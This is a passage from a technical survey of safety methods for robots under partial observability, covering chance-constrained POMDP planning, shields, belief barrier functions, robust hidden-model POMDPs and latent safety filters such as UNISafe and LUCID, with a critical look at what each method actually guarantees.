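where $\mathcal{F}$ here contains pairs of states and actions. For the bottle, the planner would compare tilting now with weighing first and tilting only after a light reading.

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) solves such problems approximately. Its planner searches a tree of possible actions and observations, and a neural network estimates the reward and the failure probability beyond the end of each branch. The planner combines the immediate failure probability $p$ and the later failure probability $p'$ as $p+(1-p)p'$, with an optional discount on later failures.

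That formula assumes that present and later failures are independent. For the single bottle above, it would overestimate the risk. In other cases it can underestimate the risk by at most $pp'$ per combination, which is tiny for small risks but can add up over a long task. The planner also raises its risk limit when no action it has explored would otherwise pass. A robot with a reliable fallback policy could use that policy instead of accepting more risk.

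In the simulations, relaxing the limit made the planner safer. In one task, the planner had to stop at a target on a line, but its position readings were accurate only far from the target. With a limit of 1 percent, it failed in about 1 percent of 100 runs, whereas a version trained with a fixed limit failed in 66 percent. Moss and colleagues attribute the difference to how the adaptive limit responds to the risks that the search finds. However, one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4.7 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the test doesn't show that the planner meets the 1 percent limit.

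*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) objects that a chance constraint averages over future observations. Suppose half the bottles are full, a full one spills with probability 0.95 when tilted, and the arm tilts only after a light reading. Before weighing, the risk of a spill is

$$0.5\times0.05\times0.95\approx2.4\ \text{percent},$$

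so the plan satisfies a 3 percent limit. But once the arm has a light reading and is about to tilt, the risk is 5 percent. A limit that applies to every later belief would forbid the tilt. The average is enough for a kitchen that only counts its total spills. If a mistake could injure someone, the limit should also hold at the moment of each decision, when the robot knows more than it did at the start.

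A chance constraint also treats a few spilled grains and a flooded worktop alike once both count as failures. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, limit severity as well, using conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst outcomes. If $M$ is the smallest safety margin during a plan, they require

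$$\text{CVaR}_{\beta}(-M)\le0 .$$

With $\beta=0.95$, the average safety margin over the worst 5 percent of outcomes must not be negative. This implies the plan is safe with probability at least 0.95 and makes large violations harder to offset than small ones. The belief covers a fixed unknown parameter, such as the mass of a bottle, and the method assumes the controller can measure the rest of the state.

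In a simulated task, a robot arm had to insert an object into a partly filled slot whose position was known only roughly. The method succeeded in 82 percent of attempts without exceeding the contact limits. A version without strong risk aversion succeeded in 55 percent, and a chance-constrained controller that used a single estimate of the position succeeded in 50 percent.

Enwerem and colleagues prove the guarantee for the exact optimization problem. The controller they ran uses a finite number of samples and penalizes violations rather than forbidding them, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Replanning also weakens the bound because they add up the risks of successive plans. At 5 percent per plan, the bound reaches 100 percent after 20 plans and guarantees nothing.

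*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) bounds the error from replacing a belief with a finite sample. Part of this bound is inversely proportional to the share of outcomes in the tail, so looking at the worst 1 percent instead of the worst 10 percent makes that part ten times larger.

### Shields that use possibilities only

A shield restricts a robot to actions after which it can still stay safe in every physical state consistent with its history. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tracks the belief support, the set of states with a probability above zero. To update this set, it needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how probable they are. The belief support is similar to the sets that track where a hidden person could be.

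After two independent light readings, the probability that the bottle is full is 0.3 percent. Because this is above zero, "full" stays in the support, and a shield against spills blocks the tilt just as it would if the bottle were almost certainly full. Only an observation that a full bottle cannot produce removes "full" from the support. If the designer declared a light reading impossible for full bottles, the arm would pour, but the proof would be wrong for one full bottle in 20.

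In exchange, the shield isn't affected by bad priors or wrong error rates. Its model must include every transition that can happen, but including impossible ones only makes the shield more cautious. The main practical obstacle is the number of possible supports, which is already about a million for a system with 20 states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) therefore combines smaller shields, each with a limit on the size of the supports it considers.

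### Barrier functions on beliefs

Ahmadi and colleagues apply the idea of a barrier to the belief itself. They call a belief unsafe if it gives the harmful states a total probability above $\lambda$. To prove that the robot's belief cannot be unsafe at time $\tau$, they look for a function $B(t,b)$ that meets three conditions:

- It is negative for every initial belief.
- It is positive for every unsafe belief at time $\tau$.
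- It never increases, whatever action the robot takes and whatever it observes.

The proof is immediate because a function that starts negative and never increases cannot become positive. Finding $B$ is the difficult part. For the pouring arm, no such $B$ exists for a small $\lambda$ if the available actions include tilting a bottle that may be full. With a fixed policy, the last condition needs to hold only for the actions that policy takes. The result limits the probability of harm at one moment, so the risk over the whole task can be much larger.

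Jahanshahi, Lavaei and Zamani (2021), in *Compositional Construction of Safety Controllers for Networks of Continuous-Space POMDPs*, bound the risk over a whole task of $T$ steps. Their barrier function depends on both the true state and the estimate, so the proof doesn't need a separate figure for the estimator's accuracy. The function is at most $\gamma$ at the start and at least $\lambda$ in the unsafe region, where $\lambda$ is now a level of the function rather than a probability. If its expected value after each step is at most the larger of $\psi$ and a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of its present value, then

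$$P(\text{failure within }T\text{ steps})\ \le\ 1-\Bigl(1-\frac{\gamma}{\lambda}\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\frac{\psi}{\lambda}\Bigr)^{T},$$

provided that $\lambda\ge\psi/\kappa$. With $\gamma/\lambda=0.01$, $\psi/\lambda=0.001$ and 100 steps, the bound is about 10 percent.

An observation can also change a belief abruptly. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026), which keeps beliefs about tracked objects, therefore analyzes the smooth prediction between observations separately from the jump at each observation. For the bottle, one light reading lowers the chance of "full" to 5.3 percent, but a subsequent heavy reading raises it to 35 percent. An arm that started tilting after the light reading may no longer have time to stop.

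### A reach-avoid method from March 2026

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, combine a belief barrier with active information gathering. Their robot must reach a goal and avoid unsafe areas although it doesn't know exactly where it is. One controller steers towards the goal as if the average estimate were correct. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusts that movement so that the robot becomes less uncertain. A safety filter then checks the result:

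1. It represents the belief by $N$ particles, each a possible physical state, and simulates how each one moves under the robot's actions with its own random disturbance.
2. For each particle, it records the lowest safety margin since the last measurement.
3. It keeps the $\lceil(N+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ particles with the best records, where $\delta$ is the tolerated risk.
4. It chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies a barrier condition for all of these particles.

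By the theorem, if step 4 always has a solution, the true state stays safe until the next measurement with probability at least $1-\delta$. Over $M$ intervals between measurements, the bound is $(1-\delta)^M$.

The proof assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, but a finite particle filter only approximates this. It also requires a barrier function that would work if the robot could observe its state, and it assumes that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. The bottle's 35 percent jump shows how the last assumption can fail, although Vahs and colleagues saw no such case in their tests.

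The proof also treats the true state as one more sample like the particles, but the filter chooses the action to suit the particles, not the true state. The action can therefore work slightly less well for the true state than for the particles. This effect is probably small with thousands of particles and only a few control inputs. An engineer could measure it by testing the action on extra particles that were not used to choose it.

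The guarantee also shrinks quickly as the number of intervals grows. One simulated robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls, and it took measurements 5 times a second for up to 10 seconds. Vahs and colleagues set its safety level to 90 percent per interval because it would not have moved otherwise. Over 50 intervals, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent. The robot actually stayed safe in 87 to 97 percent of runs, depending on the settings, so the guarantee explains almost none of its observed safety.

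To guarantee 99 percent safety over 50 intervals, $\delta$ must be about 0.0002, which takes at least 4,975 particles. An engineer should calculate $\delta$ as $1-(1-\delta_a)^{1/M}$, where $\delta_a$ is the risk allowed for the whole task. Vahs and colleagues print $1-\delta_a^{1/M}$ instead, apparently by mistake. With a 1 percent risk allowance, that formula would guarantee only a 1 percent probability of a safe run.

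In two other simulated tasks with 100 runs each, the complete system reached the goal safely in 99 and 95 percent of runs. The best tree-search planner did so in 56 and 0 percent, though these planners limited expected cost rather than the probability of failure. In the second task, the same goal-seeking controller with the safety filter but no information gathering stayed safe in 98 percent of runs. But it reached the goal safely in only 5 percent, because it was too uncertain to find a safe route. With information gathering but no filter, it stayed safe in 41 percent.

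The team also ran the system on a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. The platform started from an unknown position, located itself by touching walls, and passed through a narrow corridor to reach its goal. The filter handled 8,000 particles 50 times a second. These runs show that the calculation is fast enough for a real robot, but there were too few to measure a failure rate.

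### What no algorithm can compute

Finding the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable when the task has no fixed end, which means that no algorithm can do it for every POMDP, however long it runs. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof of this from 2000. The best policy may need unlimited memory, and even finding the best size for a limited memory is undecidable. Ahmadi and colleagues note that checking their probability limits by solving the POMDP directly is also undecidable.

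With a fixed number of steps and a finite model, a program can in principle try every policy, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations, there are about $10^{16}$ histories of 10 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this finite version of the planning problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves it efficiently in general.

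Despite these results, an engineer can verify a particular robot. If the model is finite and the policy has a finite memory, they form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A program can calculate the robot's failure probability in this model by solving linear equations. An engineer can therefore use an approximate method to find a policy and then verify that policy exactly.

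Planners that run while the robot is moving usually approximate the belief with particles, cut off the search after some number of steps, and estimate later risks with a neural network. Any of these shortcuts can make the planner miss a rare failure, so the calculated risk is an estimate and not a bound unless a separate proof limits the errors.

### Planning for several possible models

All these calculations use one POMDP, but an engineer rarely knows the exact share of full bottles or the sensor's error rate. A robust POMDP replaces the single model with a set of models and optimizes for the worst one. In many versions, the worst case can change at every step, so the plan must allow for these values shifting during the task to whichever are worst for the arm. This can be too pessimistic for a quantity that is unknown but constant.

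Galesloot and colleagues introduced the hidden-model POMDP for such cases. It contains a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities or rewards. One of them is the true model, and it stays the same throughout the task. The aim is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\min_{i}\ J^{\pi}_{M_i},$$

where $J^{\pi}_{M_i}$ is the expected reward of the policy in model $M_i$. The minimum needs no prior over the models.

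The calculation is simple for a fixed pouring rule. Suppose the share of full bottles may be 10, 50 or 90 percent, and a full bottle may read "light" with probability 0.05 or 0.2. If the arm tilts after one light reading, the risk of a spill is 2.4 percent in the original example and 17 percent in the worst model. If it waits for two independent light readings, the risks are 0.1 and 3.4 percent. If the limit is 5 percent, an engineer can accept the second rule without knowing which model is right.

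Finding a policy that works well across many models is harder. One algorithm starts with a controller that has a few memory states. A verification program finds the model in which the controller does worst, then the algorithm adjusts the controller to do better in that model, and the two steps repeat. The verification program groups models that behave alike, so it doesn't have to check each one separately.

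In one example, a robot has to get past an obstacle that may be in any of three places, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. A controller designed for one of these places hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in one of the other two. The robust controller needs only two memory states, and its chance of a collision is at most about 2 percent wherever the obstacle is.

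Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on six problems with 81 to about 131,000 models. On the largest, the best alternative achieved 64 percent of the new method's worst-case score. But on a problem with 1,600 models, training on ten randomly chosen models gave a better worst-case score within the one-hour limit than training on all of them. The tests were simulations with discrete states. In Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), Galesloot writes that real deployment will require handling continuous quantities. The guarantee also holds only if the true model is in the set. If 95 percent of the bottles in a kitchen are full, the limit calculated for kitchens where at most 90 percent are full no longer applies.

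### Can a learned latent state serve as a belief?

A belief can cover only the variables in its model, and a learned world model may have no variable for the fill level. Many such models sample their next latent state at random, but this randomness doesn't necessarily reflect uncertainty about the fill level. If 5 percent of a model's rollouts end in a spill, that doesn't mean the bottle has about a 5 percent chance of being full.

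A probabilistic world model's predictions can be roughly right if the camera eventually shows the consequence of the hidden state, such as a spill. With enough varied data and a flexible enough model, training on videos of spills can bring the share of rollouts with a spill close to the frequency with which spills followed similar histories in the recordings. But if half the training bottles were full and 90 percent of the kitchen's bottles are, the same observations that correctly gave a 5.3 percent chance of "full" in training should give 33 percent in the kitchen.

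The interpretation fails if the camera never shows the hidden quantity or its consequences. For the pan of wax, training on colour video alone does not push the model's random latent states to match the range of possible temperatures. The states could differ only in the reflections on the pan. Using a thermal camera during training can tie them to temperature, but an engineer still has to test the resulting probabilities.

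Wang and colleagues distinguish randomness in the environment from uncertainty about the model. The fill level of a particular bottle is fixed, but to a camera-only model it looks random. Engineers often train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. With these bottles, every model could correctly learn that half of them spill, so the models would agree even though none can detect which bottles are full.

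A model can also sample incorrectly over time. The contents of a closed bottle don't change between tilts, so a rollout should sample "full" or "empty" once and keep that value. A model that samples again at every step treats 100 tilts of one bottle like tilts of 100 different bottles. As the earlier example showed, this can raise the calculated total risk from the correct 1 percent to 63 percent. In other tasks, it can make the calculated risk too low.

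An engineer who wants to use the latent randomness as a belief should therefore test it against measured values of the hidden quantity:

1. Train a small network to read the fill level from each sampled latent state, and test it on recordings it hasn't seen.
2. Among all cases in which the samples give a 5 percent chance of "full", check that about 5 percent of the bottles are full under the conditions of use.
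3. Add a force reading and check that the probability changes by about as much as Bayes' rule requires.
4. Follow long rollouts and check that the contents stay the same.

Passing these tests supports using the samples as an approximate belief about the fill level under similar conditions. It provides no evidence about any other hidden quantity.

A more transparent design keeps a belief over named variables separate from the world model. For the pouring arm, this belief could be the probability that the bottle is full, which the software updates from force readings. The world model then predicts the movement separately for a full and an empty bottle, and the planner weights the two risks by their probabilities. This requires training data with labelled fill levels, but an engineer can inspect the prior and change it for a new kitchen. The belief still has only two states, full and empty,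 so after a heavy reading from a bottle of water, the planner would use the tilt that is safe for rice.

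## Safety filters computed inside a learned world model

The cart's barrier function came from an equation for its stopping distance. Nobody can write such an equation for sweets sliding in a soft bag, but a world model trained on video can predict roughly how they will move. A latent safety filter uses these predictions in place of the equation. It estimates which latent states make failure unavoidable and learns a fallback policy at the same time.

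### From recordings to a filter

Nakamura and colleagues build the filter in four steps:

1. Train a world model on recorded observations and actions. The recordings must include failures, because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the model can predict.
2. Label the recorded observations as safe or failed, and train the failure classifier $\ell(z)$ on their latent states.
3. Compute the reachability value $V(z)$ and a fallback policy inside the model's imagined rollouts, without moving the robot.
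4. At run time, predict the result of each proposed action and switch to the fallback policy if the value of the predicted latent state is too low.

The third step solves the safety Bellman equation:

$$V(z)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim f(z,a)}\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The term $\ell(z)$ is the current safety margin. In the other term, $f(z,a)$ is the model's prediction for the next latent state, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states, and the maximum selects the safest action. The outer minimum keeps the smaller of the two terms. If the model predicts a single future, $V$ is therefore the lowest margin on the best path still open to the robot. If the margins on that path are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, the value is −0.2 from the start, before anything has gone wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so high rewards at other steps could cancel out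 the failure.

Latent states contain too many numbers for an exact solution. Reinforcement learning approximates it with two networks: a critic that estimates the value and an actor that becomes the fallback policy. To make the repeated updates converge, the team adds a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

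This weights the present margin more heavily, so a distant failure counts for less. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded observation. In a car simulation, rollouts stopped after 25 steps to keep predictions from drifting too far from the recordings.

On the real arm, the filter executed the proposed action only if the predicted value was above 0.3. In theory, a threshold of zero is enough, but a higher one leaves room for numerical errors and delays.

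The average in the equation can hide a serious risk. Suppose a tilt has value 1 if the bottle is empty and −1 if it is full. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a full bottle, the average is $1-2p$, and a filter with a threshold of 0.3 accepts the tilt whenever $p$ is below 0.35. The real arm used DINO-WM, which returns a single prediction, so its filter did not weigh the two possibilities.

When the observations show everything relevant, a filter learned from images works nearly as well as one given the true state. In the car simulation, a perfect controller could have avoided an obstacle from all 250 starting states tested. The learned filter's fallback policy avoided it from 240, and a version that received the car's true state avoided it from 246.

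### Lifting an open bag of sweets

In the main hardware experiment, a robot arm with a wrist camera and an external camera handled an open bag of Skittles, and any spill counted as a failure. The team recorded 1,000 runs with random actions, another 150 lifts without a spill, and another 150 with one, then labelled the images by hand.

To get a nominal policy that was reliably dangerous, the researchers trained it on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. They had sealed the opening from the inside, so the demonstrations never contained a spill. With a normal bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter also did not interfere with a good policy, which gripped the bag in the middle and dropped one sweet in 15 lifts with or without the filter.

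The team then replayed one unsafe lift under unfamiliar conditions. The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and from the original bag on a black tablecloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and whose contents have different weights. With the classic ones, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. The team suspects that the pretrained encoder represented the bags as similar, while the dynamics model, trained on one kind of bag, mispredicted how the new ones would move. A Skittles bag refilled with something heavier could be worse, because it would look the same.

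The cameras also have to show the danger developing. If the bag's opening faces away from both cameras, a safe lift and one that is about to spill can produce the same images, which is the same prediction gap as with the opaque bottle.

### Smaller corrections with a latent barrier function

Switching to the fallback policy often prevents the spill by stopping the task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, instead look for the smallest correction that keeps enough of the safety margin. Let $Q(z,a)$ be the value after action $a$, and $\pi_s(z)$ the fallback policy's action. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

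$$Q(z,a)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \alpha\,\bigl(Q(z,\pi_s(z))-\varepsilon\bigr),\qquad 0\le\alpha<1 .$$

With $\alpha=0.85$, the chosen action must keep at least 85 percent of the margin above $\varepsilon$ that the fallback's action would keep. The filter can score 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds.

The original value function is a poor guide for this search. Its classifier jumps from clearly safe to clearly failed, so almost all actions score alike until the last moment. The team therefore adds a training penalty that makes the margin change gradually between safe and failed examples, using the same labels. If the margin's steepest slope is $L_\ell$, and the distance between two nearby states can grow by at most a factor of $L_f$ per step, they prove that the slope of the value function satisfies

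$$L_V\ \le\ L_\ell\,\max\Bigl\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Bigr\},\qquad \gamma L_f<1 .$$

This shows that a gradual margin is enough for a gradual value function, not that it is always necessary. With $\gamma=0.99$, the condition on $L_f$ also allows nearby states to move apart by only about 1 percent per step, and they probably separate faster than that when sweets start to slide.

The team also trained the critic on equal numbers of rollouts from a task-oriented policy and the fallback policy, because the critic has to judge the nominal policy's actions but is usually trained only on the fallback policy's. Without this mixture, the filter allowed spills in 20 percent of trials with a dangerous prerecorded lift.

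In 60 trials with a learned nominal policy, the unfiltered arm spilled sweets in 62 percent and lifted the bag safely in the other 38 percent. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38 percent because the arm stalled in the other trials. The barrier filter also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80 percent. If the trials were independent, 60 runs without a spill are still compatible with a true spill rate of almost 5 percent.

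### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

Gaps in the recordings can make a latent filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura's team trained the car's world model without right turns, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the more dangerous error. When the recordings didn't include a forbidden area, the world model predicted that a simulated car driving into it would suddenly reappear in a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions can learn to rate the forbidden area as safe.

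Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state, each with its own estimate of the spread. It measures how much they disagree:

$$u=H\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k\Bigr)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(f_k).$$

Here $f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, $u$ is zero. If they predict narrow distributions in different places, $u$ is large, which suggests that the recordings do not determine the answer. UNISafe then replaces the safety margin with

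$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin becomes negative when the classifier detects a failure or when the disagreement exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$. Because the Bellman equation uses this margin, the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

In one simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top block falling off. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41 percent of runs without a filter, 30 percent with the original latent filter and 20 percent with UNISafe. UNISafe also left 8 percent of runs unfinished, compared with 1 percent for the original filter. On a real arm playing Jenga, the team replayed 50 recorded movements that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe again allowed fewer failures than the original filter.

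UNISafe does not solve the opaque-bottle problem, because networks that have all learned that spills and clean pours are equally likely do not disagree. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their method optimizes expected safety and assumes no unknown disturbances.

### Planning inside calibrated error tubes

In June 2026, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, published a planner that allows for prediction errors explicitly. It uses a joint-embedding world model whose latent state also records how the image has changed recently. The planner works as follows:

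1. On held-out recordings, measure the error $e$ of each one-step prediction. A network supplies a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the expected size and shape of the error in each situation, which gives the score $r=e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e$.
2. Set a threshold that a new score exceeds with probability at most $\delta/T$, where $T$ is the number of planned steps and $\delta$ the tolerated risk.
3. Plan a path together with a feedback controller, and calculate how far errors within the threshold could push the latent state from the path. The possible states form a tube around it.
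4. Accept the plan only if the whole tube stays on the safe side of a failure classifier and inside the region covered by the recordings.

If each of $T$ steps has a risk of at most $\delta/T$, the total risk is at most $\delta$. For 15 steps and a total risk of 10 percent, the limit is 0.67 percent per step, which requires at least 149 held-out transitions.

The team simulated about 35 starts and goals for each of three tasks. When two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, the planner avoided the obstacle in every run and reached the goal in 89 percent. Versions of the planner without tubes avoided it in 69 to 78 percent of runs, and the original latent filter did so in 37 percent. When an arm had to keep a cube below a height limit, the planner did so in 94 percent of runs, compared with 25 to 31 percent without tubes. The team also moved a real rope with two arms, but that test used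 the planner without safety constraints, so it provides no evidence about the tubes.

A calibrated error threshold can exclude a rare hidden event. Suppose a spill begins in one of every 400 recorded transitions. That is 0.25 percent, below the 0.67 percent allowed per step, so the threshold may exclude every spill. The 10 percent limit can still be correct for runs like the recorded ones, but spills can be more frequent than the limit allows if the planner tilts bottles more often than the people who made the recordings did.

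### LUCID and the worst plausible prediction

The barrier functions for the cart used a set of disturbances measured in newtons, but a latent state has no physical units. An arbitrary change to its numbers may not correspond to anything physically possible. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) therefore introduces a method, LUCID, that defines a disturbance as a change in the model's prediction. Its example is a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement can serve the egg or flip it over, depending on the egg's mass and the oil on the spatula.

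For a latent state $z$ and an action $a$, LUCID treats a distribution $p$ over next states as plausible if it belongs to the set

$$\mathcal{P}(z,a)=\Bigl\{p:\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p\,\Vert\,f(z,a)\bigr)\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}},\ \ P_{z'\sim p}\bigl(s(z')>\varepsilon_s\bigr)\le\alpha\Bigr\}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $p$ departs from the model's prediction $f(z,a)$. This type of world model is trained to reduce the same divergence between its prediction and the latent state inferred from the next image, so the divergence reflects the learned dynamics better than an ordinary distance between latent states. The score $s(z')$ comes from a separate network trained on recorded latent states and is high for unfamiliar ones. The condition on $s$ rules out implausible imagined failures.

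When the model assigns probabilities to distinct outcomes, making an outcome of probability $q$ certain requires a divergence of $\ln(1/q)$, so a limit of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}} = 3$ allows any outcome with a predicted probability of at least 5 percent to become certain. When the model predicts a single number with a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit allows the mean to shift by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ if the standard deviation stays the same. The limit therefore allows little deviation toward bad outcomes when the model is confident.

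Seo and Bajcsy set both thresholds using the largest score from each held-out run. The calibration compares each prediction with what the next image showed, so the set is meant to contain individual outcomes as well as averages.

They then put an adversary into the Bellman equation:

$$V(z)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(z,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim p}\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

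The robot chooses an action, and the adversary answers with the plausible prediction that is worst for that action. Searching the whole set would take too long, so a network plays the adversary. It receives the world model's prediction and outputs a change to its average and spread or, for a model with discrete latent states, to the scores of the categories. Training repeats these steps:

1. Start from a recorded observation and imagine a rollout in which the fallback policy acts and the adversary alters each prediction. Stop if the state becomes unfamiliar.
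2. Update the critic so that its values agree better with the equation.
3. Update the adversary to lower the value, with a penalty for exceeding either threshold.
4. Update the fallback policy to raise the value against the current adversary.

In the block simulation described below, the adversary was updated four times for each update of the fallback policy, so the policy trained against an opponent that had time to adapt. The adversary is not used at run time. The filter accepts a proposed action if the critic gives it a positive value and otherwise uses the fallback policy.

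The team first tested LUCID on simulated cars for which they could calculate the correct answer. When an unknown drift of up to 0.3 m/s in each direction pushed the car, the ordinary latent filter rated 34 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 6.6 percent for LUCID. Halving the divergence limit raised that figure for LUCID to 27 percent. Doubling the limit made LUCID reject 73 percent of safe states, and removing the familiarity condition made it reject 76 percent.

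### Hidden mass and friction

In a more realistic simulation, an arm tilted an orange block so that a green block on top slid onto a blue one. For each run, the simulator drew the green block's mass from 0.8 to 1.2 kg, its static friction coefficient from 0.2 to 0.8 and its dynamic friction coefficient from 0.1 to 0.5. It also varied how strongly the block bounced. The robot received only camera images and its own joint positions.

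LUCID never estimates the mass or the friction. The world model learned from about 3,000 runs in which similar-looking blocks moved differently, so its prediction for a given tilt can include both a block that slides and one that stays put. The adversary shifts this prediction towards the plausible outcome that leads to a fall, and the fallback policy learns to act safely even then. Two nominal policies, one based on Dreamer and the other a diffusion policy, each completed 2,000 runs per filter:

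| Filter | Dreamer policy: failures | Dreamer policy: successes | Diffusion policy: failures | Diffusion policy: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 44% | 42% | 55% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 54% | 45% | 40% | 56% |
| LUCID without the familiarity condition | 43% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| LUCID | 19% | 73% | 24% | 63% |

To isolate the effect of the hidden quantities, the team replayed 100 successful human-controlled runs with 20 combinations of mass, friction and bounce. Only 10 of the 100 action sequences avoided failure under all 20 combinations without a filter, compared with 77 with LUCID. LUCID reduced the overall failure rate from 47 to 11 percent, but the success rate rose only from 33 to 34 percent. Most of the prevented failures therefore became unfinished attempts, whose share rose from 20 to 55 percent.

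Some of this caution may be unnecessary because a block's friction stays constant during a run, while the assumed worst case can change at every step, as in many robust POMDPs.

LUCID also helped when the physics was fixed and the uncertainty came from the learned model and from details barely visible in the images, such as small differences in the block's position. With the Dreamer policy, 56 percent of runs failed without a filter, 39 percent with the ordinary latent filter and 18 percent with LUCID.

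For the hardware test, Seo and Bajcsy recorded 900 human-controlled attempts to serve a fried egg, with the spatula left bare or covered with Scotch tape or heavy-duty tape to vary the friction. They report that LUCID's safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent. They replayed 20 successful and 30 failed attempts on all three surfaces. LUCID kept failures low on each, whereas the ordinary latent filter worked only on some.

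The adversary can also help a robot choose among several proposed movements. When the robot used LUCID's pessimistic predictions to pick the best of eight candidates, its success rate rose from 35 to 70 percent. Using the ordinary predictions did not improve it. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### What is guaranteed, and about which system

None of these methods proves that the physical robot will avoid harm. Their mathematical results concern different parts of the system:

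| Method | What is proved or calibrated | Which system it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original latent filter | No formal guarantee for the trained filter | An exact solution would apply only to the learned latent model | Errors in the model, the classifier and the value function |
| Latent barrier function | A limit on how steeply the value function can change | An idealized system with a known state and exact dynamics | Whether the trained filter is safe |
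| UNISafe | In most new runs like the recorded ones, most transitions count as familiar | The uncertainty score of latent transitions | How many dangerous transitions also count as familiar |
| Calibrated tubes | The latent state stays in the tube for $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Latent states computed from the robot's real images | Whether every state in the tube is physically safe |
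| LUCID | An exact solution never overestimates safety for any dynamics in the set; calibration covers a new run with a chosen probability | The latent model and the latent states computed from new images | Training errors, and physical differences that the encoder loses |

UNISafe's calibration limits how often the filter raises a false alarm by mistaking a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one. The recordings contain no examples of unknown hazards, so they cannot be used to estimate how many the filter would miss.

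The tube theorem comes closest to a statement about the running robot, but it relies on several assumptions. The prediction errors during operation must be exchangeable with those in the recordings, even though the planner chooses its own actions. The controller calculates the tube from a linear approximation of the dynamics, and the theorem assumes that the disturbance sets contain the calibrated errors along the real path. The classifier is calibrated separately, and this calibration covers a new unsafe image of the same kind as those used for calibration, but it does not ensure that the classifier is right about every state in a tube.

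LUCID's theorem assumes that the latent state contains everything needed to predict what follows and that the true latent dynamics are always in the set. Calibration supports the second assumption only up to a certain probability, and only for runs like the recorded ones. The filter changes which states the robot visits, and Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that this can weaken the coverage. The penalties on the adversary are also soft, and neither the adversary nor the fallback policy is guaranteed to be optimal.

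Even if all these assumptions held, the physical safety margin could be lower than the latent value by the fiber defect, the gap between physical states that the encoder merges. The cameras show whether the egg has flipped, but even a perfect bound on the colour camera's latent state would not limit the temperature of the hot wax.

### Variation that the recordings lack

A disturbance set learned from data can emphasize a recorded difficulty, but it can't reliably add a missing one. In the block simulation, a block on a slope starts to slide when the tangent of the slope's angle exceeds the static friction coefficient. If the simulator's coefficient is the friction between the two blocks, values from 0.2 to 0.8 correspond to sliding angles between about 11 and 39 degrees. When the arm slowly tilts the block to 8 degrees, below this range, the green block stays in place in every recording.

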